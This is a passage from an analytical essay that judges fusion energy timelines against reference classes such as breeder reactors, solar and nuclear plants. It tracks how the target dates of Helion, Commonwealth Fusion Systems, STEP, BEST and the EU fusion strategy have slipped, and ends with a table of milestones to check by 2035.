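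Breeder reactors are an even closer parallel because, like fusion, they appealed mainly for their almost unlimited fuel. A breeder turns uranium-238, which ordinary reactors mostly waste, into plutonium, and can make more fuel than it consumes. AEC's *WASH 1184* records a presidential commitment to demonstrate a large breeder by 1980. GAO reported in 1975 that officials projected 186 commercial breeders in the United States by 2000 and 1,178 by the end of 2019. Utilities and manufacturers told GAO that the early part of this projection was optimistic, because they would have to order plants before anyone had tested the main components. The date for the first commercial breeder had already moved from 1984 to 1987 in six years, a slip rate of 0.5. Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant in 1983, and the United States has never had a commercial breeder.

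Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, found that no other country had deployed a breeder reactor commercially either. The physics had worked for six decades, but breeders were not competitive because uranium turned out to be plentiful and reactors cooled by liquid sodium were expensive and often broke down. At a historically high price of $130 a kilogram, uranium adds about 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour from an ordinary reactor. A breeder that cost only 25% more to build would add about 1.3 cents, so it couldn't pay for itself even if its fuel were free. Gennadi Pshakin, one of the contributors, did not share this pessimism, and Russia has run a breeder since 1980.

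### Solar did better than the official forecasts

Official forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power and underestimated its growth. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that figure in 2016. The forecast implied growth of about 12% a year, but the actual rate was about 40%.

The usual explanation is that small, factory-made units improve faster than large, custom-built ones. If costs follow an experience curve, they fall with each doubling of total output, and makers of small units double their output far more often. It takes 2.5 million solar panels of 400 watts each to match the capacity of one 1,000-megawatt power station, so panel makers go through about 21 doublings to add the capacity that a power station's builders add with their first unit. Panel makers can also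 test a new design within months, whereas a power station's builders may wait a decade to learn whether a change was worth making.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues take this argument further. They call solar, wind, pipelines and transmission lines "modular natives" because each consists of a basic unit repeated many times. These four types overran by 12% on average, and the other 19 by 54%. But the four are the types with the smallest overruns, and the researchers classified them after noticing that the top of the ranking looked modular, so the comparison is partly circular. It is also largely a comparison between pipelines, which make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, and computing projects, which make up more than half of the projects of the other 19 types.

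Their figures for solar don't quite fit together either. They say that panels become 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, that production doubles about every three years, and that costs fell by 90% in a decade. But the roughly three doublings in a decade would cut costs by only about half, so either production grew much faster or something else also made panels cheaper. Greig and colleagues add that falling prices probably helped solar farms stay within budget, because panels often became cheaper between the estimate and the purchase. Solar's small overruns are therefore partly due to falling panel prices, not only to simple construction.

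The general argument is still plausible because it explains why costs fell for solar panels and often rose for reactors. But people usually illustrate it with solar power, which they already know succeeded. A fair test would also include small factory-made products that never became cheap, and nobody has collected those cases in the same way.

### Where compact fusion would fall

Compact fusion plants have features of both groups. Factories can make superconducting tape by the kilometre, and a tokamak needs many similar magnets. Even ITER's assembly crew got faster with practice, but the machine has only nine modules, so the crew will have no more to assemble once the ring is complete. A company that sold dozens of identical plants could keep improving.

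Small output is weaker evidence than it seems that compact fusion plants will avoid cost overruns. Sovacool and Ryu found a significantly higher risk of overruns in projects above 1,561 megawatts. Compact designs fall far below that, but so do many fission reactors, and nuclear plants cost twice their estimates on average. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports that in the 2014 data, larger projects had larger overruns only among dams, and that larger wind and solar farms overran less. A larger wind farm mostly just has more of the same turbines, which suggests that repetition matters more than size.

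The first compact tokamak will still need much of the custom work that delayed ITER, so its cost and schedule are best compared with those of nuclear plants and dams. A twentieth copy might be closer to a fossil-fuelled plant, which is also large but uses well-tested equipment. Solar would be a fair comparison only if most of the plant were finished in a factory and then connected on site. Some companies hope to reach that point, but they would have to build and sell the early plants first.

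### Does a breakthrough have a reference class?

No one has ever built a fusion power station, so supporters of fusion can reasonably object that no past project resembles one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have heard the same objection from many project managers. They asked the managers of 219 computing projects to rate their project's uniqueness from one to ten, and each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points larger. They found that, for all 59 projects that scored seven or more, someone in the same organisation or industry had already done something similar.

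They conclude that believing a project is unique causes overruns because managers stop learning from others. The survey can't fully establish that, since difficult projects may both feel unique and cost more, although complexity alone had no significant effect. Computing projects also have closer precedents than fusion does, since installing a familiar program in a new country is much less novel than making net electricity from a plasma for the first time.

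A better reply is to consider the plant's parts separately. Concrete, turbines, cooling systems, cryogenic equipment, welding and licensing all have track records, and ITER's delays so far have come from this kind of work. Only the plasma, the blanket and the way they work together lack a close precedent. Novelty may not make construction overruns much worse. Among the 202 reactors in Oxford Global Projects' data, the seven first-of-a-kind reactors did not overrun their budgets significantly more than later ones, though seven is too few to be conclusive.

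In 2004, Sweden found a practical way to use an imperfect reference class when it had to decide how much to charge the nuclear industry for dismantling its reactors. No country had completed such a programme. The official in charge proposed using the cost overruns of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum and raising the charge as real data arrived. Flyvbjerg had at first told him that no comparison was possible, but later admitted that he had made the mistake he warns others about.

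For fusion, too, the dates from a reference class are best read as a minimum. Dams and reactors nearly always produce electricity once workers finish them, but the first fusion plant could open on schedule and use more electricity than it generates. In the example above, based on the nuclear class, the plant has about a 50% chance of opening by early 2039. If engineers also put the chance of net electricity at 50%, and the two are independent, the plant has a 25% chance of opening and producing net electricity by then.

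## Company and government targets now being tested

Reference classes describe average projects, but a company can show it is better than average by meeting its own target dates. Two American companies, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), have been announcing dates long enough to have a track record. Britain, China and the European Union have also set targets, though not all of them are for producing electricity.

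### Helion's dates since 2014

Helion fires two rings of plasma at each other and compresses the merged plasma with magnets. SNS's *Profile on* (2025), a newsletter article about the company, reproduces a critic's list of forecasts from its early years. The table combines some of them with later targets:

| Year stated | Milestone | Expected | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Net energy gain | 2017 | 3 |
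| 2014 | Profitable fusion energy | 2019 | 5 |
| 2015 | 50-megawatt pilot plant | 2019 | 4 |
| 2016 | Commercial power | 2022 | 6 |
| 2018 | Energy break-even | 2021 | 3 |
| 2021 | Net electricity from the Polaris prototype | 2024 | 3 |
| 2023 | Electricity for Microsoft from the Orion plant | 2028 | 5 |

Helion has announced none of the results due by 2024, and its Polaris machine started running only at the end of that year. Helion predicted net energy in three years in both 2014 and 2021, and commercial power in five years in both 2014 and 2023. Both target dates therefore moved back one year for each year that passed, a slip rate of 1.

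The early entries are second-hand, and several come from a technology news site. But Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, also reports that in 2014 Helion aimed for net energy gain within three years. Helion had little money then, and its chief executive, David Kirtley, made that forecast conditional on the physics working. Neither reason excuses the target date of 2024, which Helion gave when it announced a $500 million funding round.

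### What Helion changed in 2026

Helion calls its 2023 deal with Microsoft the first agreement to sell fusion electricity. According to Scientific American, Helion agreed to open its Orion plant in Malaga, Washington, by 2028 and to supply 50 megawatts by 2029, with financial penalties if it fails.

In February 2026 Helion (2026) announced that Polaris had achieved D-T fusion and reached 150 million °C, both firsts for a private company. That temperature, about 13 keV, is close to the best value for D-T fuel. Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist, reviewed Helion's diagnostic data and said he saw evidence for both results. But physicists first produced D-T fusion in 1938, and TFTR's plasma was more than three times as hot in 1995. The announcement gives no density, confinement time or energy yield, so outsiders can't calculate the triple product or the gain.

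Kirtley said then that Helion was on schedule to deliver "first electrons to the grid in 2028" (Blum, 2026, *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*). Helion had not yet begun to assemble Orion's fusion machine. In June it obtained two state licences, one for radioactive materials and one for air emissions, which allowed it to start work on the part of the plant that will house the generator (Łysoń, 2026, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*).

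By September Helion had become more cautious. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, compared its current statements with earlier ones:

| Subject | Earlier statement | Statement by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orion in 2028 | It will begin producing electricity | It will "begin initial operations", which Helion doesn't define |
| Orion at 50 megawatts | After "an initial ramp-up period" | Not before 2029 or 2030 |
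| Polaris | Net electricity | "Demonstrating electricity from fusion" |

Helion's target year for Orion is still 2028, but on its page about the plant the company no longer promises electricity that year. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028". It is unclear whether that includes supplying power, and both companies declined to comment. Reaching 50 megawatts in 2029 would still meet the terms Scientific American reported, but reaching it in 2030 would be a year late.

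The change for Polaris is larger. Helion's *Measuring electricity production from fusion* describes running the machine without fusion to find its normal losses, then looking for extra energy in the capacitors that power it. Polaris can store 50 megajoules for each pulse. If it normally recovered 45 of them and fusion raised that to 45.1, Helion would have demonstrated electricity from fusion, but the pulse would still have used 4.9 megajoules more than it returned.

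Helion says it made the change because "net electricity" was poorly defined and confused people. Neuhauser points out that the term is common in the industry and has a specific meaning.

### How much gain Helion needs

Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* relies on Wurzel and Hsu's point that a machine which recovers nearly all its input energy needs little fusion. Let $\eta$ be the share of energy that survives the trip from the capacitors to the plasma and back, and $f$ the share of fusion energy in charged particles, the only part a magnetic field can capture. Leaving out the rest of the plant's needs, the machine breaks even at a scientific gain of

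$$Q = \frac{1}{f}\left(\frac{1}{\eta}-1\right)$$

With 95% recovery and 90% efficiency in heating the plasma, $\eta$ is 0.855. Deuterium and helium-3, for which $f$ is close to 1, would need a gain of only about 0.17. D-T fuel, for which $f$ is 0.2, would need 0.85. If $\eta$ fell to 0.7, the required gains would rise to about 0.43 and 2.1. The argument is sound, but it depends on an efficiency that Helion has not publicly demonstrated with a fusing plasma.

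Neuhauser reports that two academic papers published in 2026 cast doubt on whether Helion can reach even these gains. In one, Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. He says he is pessimistic about every fusion company's prospects of making electricity. In the other, Karl Lackner's group in Germany disputes Helion's assumption that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons, which would reduce the energy needed to keep the reaction going. Helion replies that its pulses end before the nuclei have time to cool and that it recovers energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest. Published measurements from Polaris could settle much of this dispute.

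### SPARC has slipped, but ARC has not

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has a better record, although its dates have slipped too. In 2021 it planned to start SPARC, its experimental tokamak in Massachusetts, in 2025. By January 2026 it expected first plasma in 2027, according to *Fusion power nearly ready for prime time as Commonwealth builds first pilot* (Blum, 2026). The date slipped two years in about five, or roughly 0.4 years per year.

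According to the same article, SPARC would be nearly complete by the end of 2026. Fusion Energy Base reports that by the summer, chief executive Bob Mumgaard put it at about 80% built and expected construction to finish in early to mid 2027. If construction lasts until the middle of 2027, the team will have only a few months to prepare for first plasma that year, and a gain above 1 could easily come in 2028.

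SPARC is meant to lead to ARC, a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia. CFS has kept ARC's date in the early 2030s while SPARC has slipped, which leaves less time to learn from SPARC before ARC starts. If ARC is due in 2032, it was six years away in 2026. If it slipped at the same rate as SPARC, it would take ten years instead and start in 2036.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is saving time by working on SPARC and ARC at once. In September 2026 it announced its largest single order of superconducting tape, for ARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). The American planners of 1976 took a similar risk when they scheduled a decision on their ignition reactor before TFTR had run. CFS can still change ARC's design if SPARC produces unexpected results, but changes become more expensive as it orders more parts.

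### Why stronger magnets allow a smaller tokamak

A magnetic field can hold only a limited plasma pressure, and the limit grows with the square of the field strength, $B$. At a given temperature, the number of fusion reactions grows with the square of the pressure, so the fusion power, $P$, from a plasma of volume $V$ follows

$$\frac{P}{V} \propto \beta^2 B^4$$

where $\beta$ is the plasma pressure divided by the magnetic pressure. SPARC's maximum field is 12.2 tesla, compared with ITER's 5.3. At the same $\beta$ and temperature, SPARC could produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre.

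A stronger field also helps a small plasma keep its heat. Charged particles spiral around field lines, and at 12.2 tesla the spirals are less than half as wide as at 5.3 tesla, so heat takes longer to leak across a given distance. The stronger field lets a machine of the same size carry a larger plasma current without becoming unstable, which further improves confinement.

World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives SPARC's expected output as 50–100 megawatts of fusion power at a gain above 10. SPARC's plasma would fill about 20 cubic metres, a fortieth of the volume of ITER's. It would therefore produce 2.5–5 megawatts per cubic metre, four to eight times as much as ITER's. The increase is much smaller than 28-fold partly because SPARC's designers kept the pressure further below the stability limit.

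The older superconductors in ITER's magnets carry much less current in very strong fields, and the field is stronger at the coil than in the plasma. High-temperature superconducting tape still carries large currents at 20 tesla, a field strength CFS reached with a test magnet in 2021. At that strength the field pushes on the coil with about 1,600 times atmospheric pressure, so much of the magnet has to be steel. CFS had tested 13 of SPARC's 18 main magnets by August 2026, and Shankland quotes one of its engineers as saying they perform almost identically.

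If the design calculations are right, SPARC should pass a gain of 1 by a wide margin. A gain of 10 takes four times the triple product of a gain of 1, so the plasma's triple product could fall almost three-quarters short of its design value and SPARC would still break even. Shankland also describes two ways to break even: running the magnets at full field with an ordinary plasma, or at a lower field in high-confinement mode. Confident predictions can still fail, as in NIF's first campaign, but SPARC extends a type of machine that physicists have measured for decades.

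### What SPARC will leave untested

SPARC has no turbine and no breeding blanket, so it can't show that a fusion plant can sell electricity or make its own tritium. Its pulses will last about ten seconds, too short for its walls to receive the neutron dose that a power plant's walls would. It also won't show how long superconducting tape survives beside a plasma that runs for months, or how quickly robots can replace the reactor's internal parts.

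CFS has begun work on some of these problems. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced in *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* that it had joined a British programme to test tritium breeding. Such tests can check the calculated breeding ratio, but a complete blanket also has to carry away heat and release its tritium without long interruptions. CFS has also published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics, which it announced in June 2026. Outsiders can use them to check CFS's assumptions, while Helion's critics can check Helion's only in part, but the results are still predictions because ARC has not been built.

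### Other companies and national programmes

Pacific Fusion, a Californian company, plans to crush small fuel targets with large pulses of current. It aims for a shot in 2030 that releases more fusion energy than the whole machine stores beforehand. POWER Magazine's *Pacific Fusion Says Pulsed-Power Prototype Hits Milestone at National Lab* (2026) reports on a prototype at Lawrence Livermore in July. The company broke ground on its test site in New Mexico in late August. The 2030 target is stricter than a scientific gain of 1 because it counts energy lost before reaching the fuel, but it doesn't include generating electricity.

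In December 2025, TAE Technologies planned to start building a 50-megawatt plant in 2026 and to produce power in 2031. The company's best triple product in Wurzel and Hsu's collection, from 2021, is nearly 5,000 times lower than a tokamak needs for a gain of 1 with D-T fuel. Unless TAE has far better unpublished results, its 2031 target is very hard to believe.

Britain has a later target, 2040, for STEP (Spherical Tokamak for Energy Production), a prototype power plant for the site of a former coal power station in Nottinghamshire. The government set that date in 2019 and has kept it, so the slip rate is 0 so far. STEP would supply at least 100 megawatts to the grid and make its own tritium. Britain also published a new fusion strategy in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026). A date 14 years away is easy to keep, though, and the target won't really be tested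 until builders have to finish the parts.

China's next large machine is BEST, a superconducting tokamak under construction in Hefei. Its builders expect to finish it around the end of 2027 and generate some electricity with it by about 2030. If both projects keep to their plans, BEST and SPARC will compete to be the first tokamak with a gain above 1. Generating a small amount of electricity would be a useful test of the whole process from fusion to power generation, but BEST could still consume more electricity than it produces.

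### The European Commission's 2034 date

On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published its first fusion strategy. By 2034 the Commission wants a framework of rules, finance and industrial support that would let companies build power plants. Feore states that the date "is not a target for generating electricity". The headline of *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap*, from The Brussels Times (2026), describes the strategy as "pledging power plants and pilot facilities by 2034", which is wrong about the power plants.

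World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026) quotes the EU's strategy as setting out steps "to accelerate EU fusion commercialisation by 2034". A reader could easily misread this as a target for commercial plants, and in 2034 critics could count it as another missed forecast.

The European Commission also wants two test facilities, one for magnetic fusion and one for laser fusion, to be running by the early 2030s, though neither would generate electricity. In *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026), the Commission expects interested member states to build and pay for them, but the sites are undecided and the designs are at an early stage. TFTR took more than six years from the 1976 plan to first plasma, even though it already had a budget and a specification, so the early 2030s look optimistic.

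Europe's new funding for fusion is modest. A partnership with industry has about €154 million, half of it from the EU's Euratom programme, and a separate fund for start-ups has €40 million. Research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva acknowledged that even doubling Euratom's budget wouldn't be enough. The Fusion Industry Association welcomed Europe's strategy but warned that public facilities must not compete with private ones.

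### Magnets, money and missed dates

The new magnets are the strongest reason to expect better forecasts this time. CFS has built and tested them, and they allow tokamaks to be smaller. Earlier tokamaks were slow and expensive to build because of their size. NIF's results are a weaker reason, because they provide little evidence about tokamaks or Helion's machine.

Private investors can also finance a machine without waiting for seven governments to agree. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), a Financial Times excerpt posted on nuclear-news, a website critical of nuclear power, cites data from the company PitchBook showing that fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The previous record was $3.3 billion, for all of 2025.

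CFS raised $1 billion in that period and Helion $465 million, together almost two-fifths of the total if PitchBook counts both rounds in full. Zaharieva put all venture capital investment in fusion start-ups to date at €11.5 billion, less than half of what Europe alone expects to spend on ITER. CFS's latest $1 billion won't cover the full cost of ARC, and the company will probably find the rest easier to raise if SPARC works.

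Having many companies try different designs should raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but it helps less when the designs depend on solving the same problems. As an invented example, suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of net electricity by 2035. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. But most of them need a working blanket, tough materials and a supply of tritium. If there is a 50% chance that these shared problems stop everyone, and each company has a 20% chance otherwise, the overall probability falls to 45%.

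Incentives haven't changed much since the 1970s, when Congress rewarded early dates with larger budgets. Neuhauser attributes Helion's $15.5 billion valuation to its promise to commercialise fusion years before its competitors. A week after his article appeared, Helion announced another $35 million for its latest round (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). Investors had probably agreed to much of that earlier, but the episode suggests that a company can weaken a target without losing its funding.

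Experts outside the companies disagree about what fusion can achieve in the next decade. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, told the Financial Times that connecting a fusion plant to the grid "will never happen" in the next five to ten years. Troy Carter of Oak Ridge National Laboratory thinks a pilot plant is feasible in the 2030s, but not if one company works alone. Both have a stake in the question, since Bécoulet works for a slower public project and Carter's laboratory would benefit from more cooperation with industry. Both could be right if the first plant arrives in the late 2030s.

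### What should happen by 2027, 2030 and 2035

The table lists observations that outsiders could use to check the targets. Some rows give a project's own date, while others give earlier steps, such as the start of ARC's construction, that must happen for the later date to be realistic. The last column lists results that companies or governments might announce as successes but would not meet the test.

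| By the end of | Project | What should be observed | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | SPARC | First plasma | A finished building or more magnet tests |
| 2027 | Polaris | Published measurements of electricity in and out | A higher temperature alone |
| 2027 | BEST | Completed assembly | Delivery of large parts |
| 2030 | SPARC | A gain well above 1 in repeated D-T pulses | A gain estimated from deuterium alone |
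| 2030 | Orion | 50 megawatts sold to the grid, after its own use, for months | A grid connection or "initial operations" |
| 2030 | ARC | Full funding, main construction under way and a tested section of blanket | A site, a permit or a customer |
| 2030 | Pacific Fusion | More fusion energy than the machine stored for the shot | A record number of neutrons |
| 2030 | BEST | Electricity from fusion heat, with the plant's own consumption published | A long pulse without significant fusion |
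| 2035 | ARC | About 400 megawatts sold for most of a year, with tritium from its own blanket | A brief period of net electricity |
| 2035 | European Union | Rules in force, both test facilities running and a company building a plant | A published framework |
| 2035 | STEP | Major parts built and assembly under way for 2040 | A completed design |
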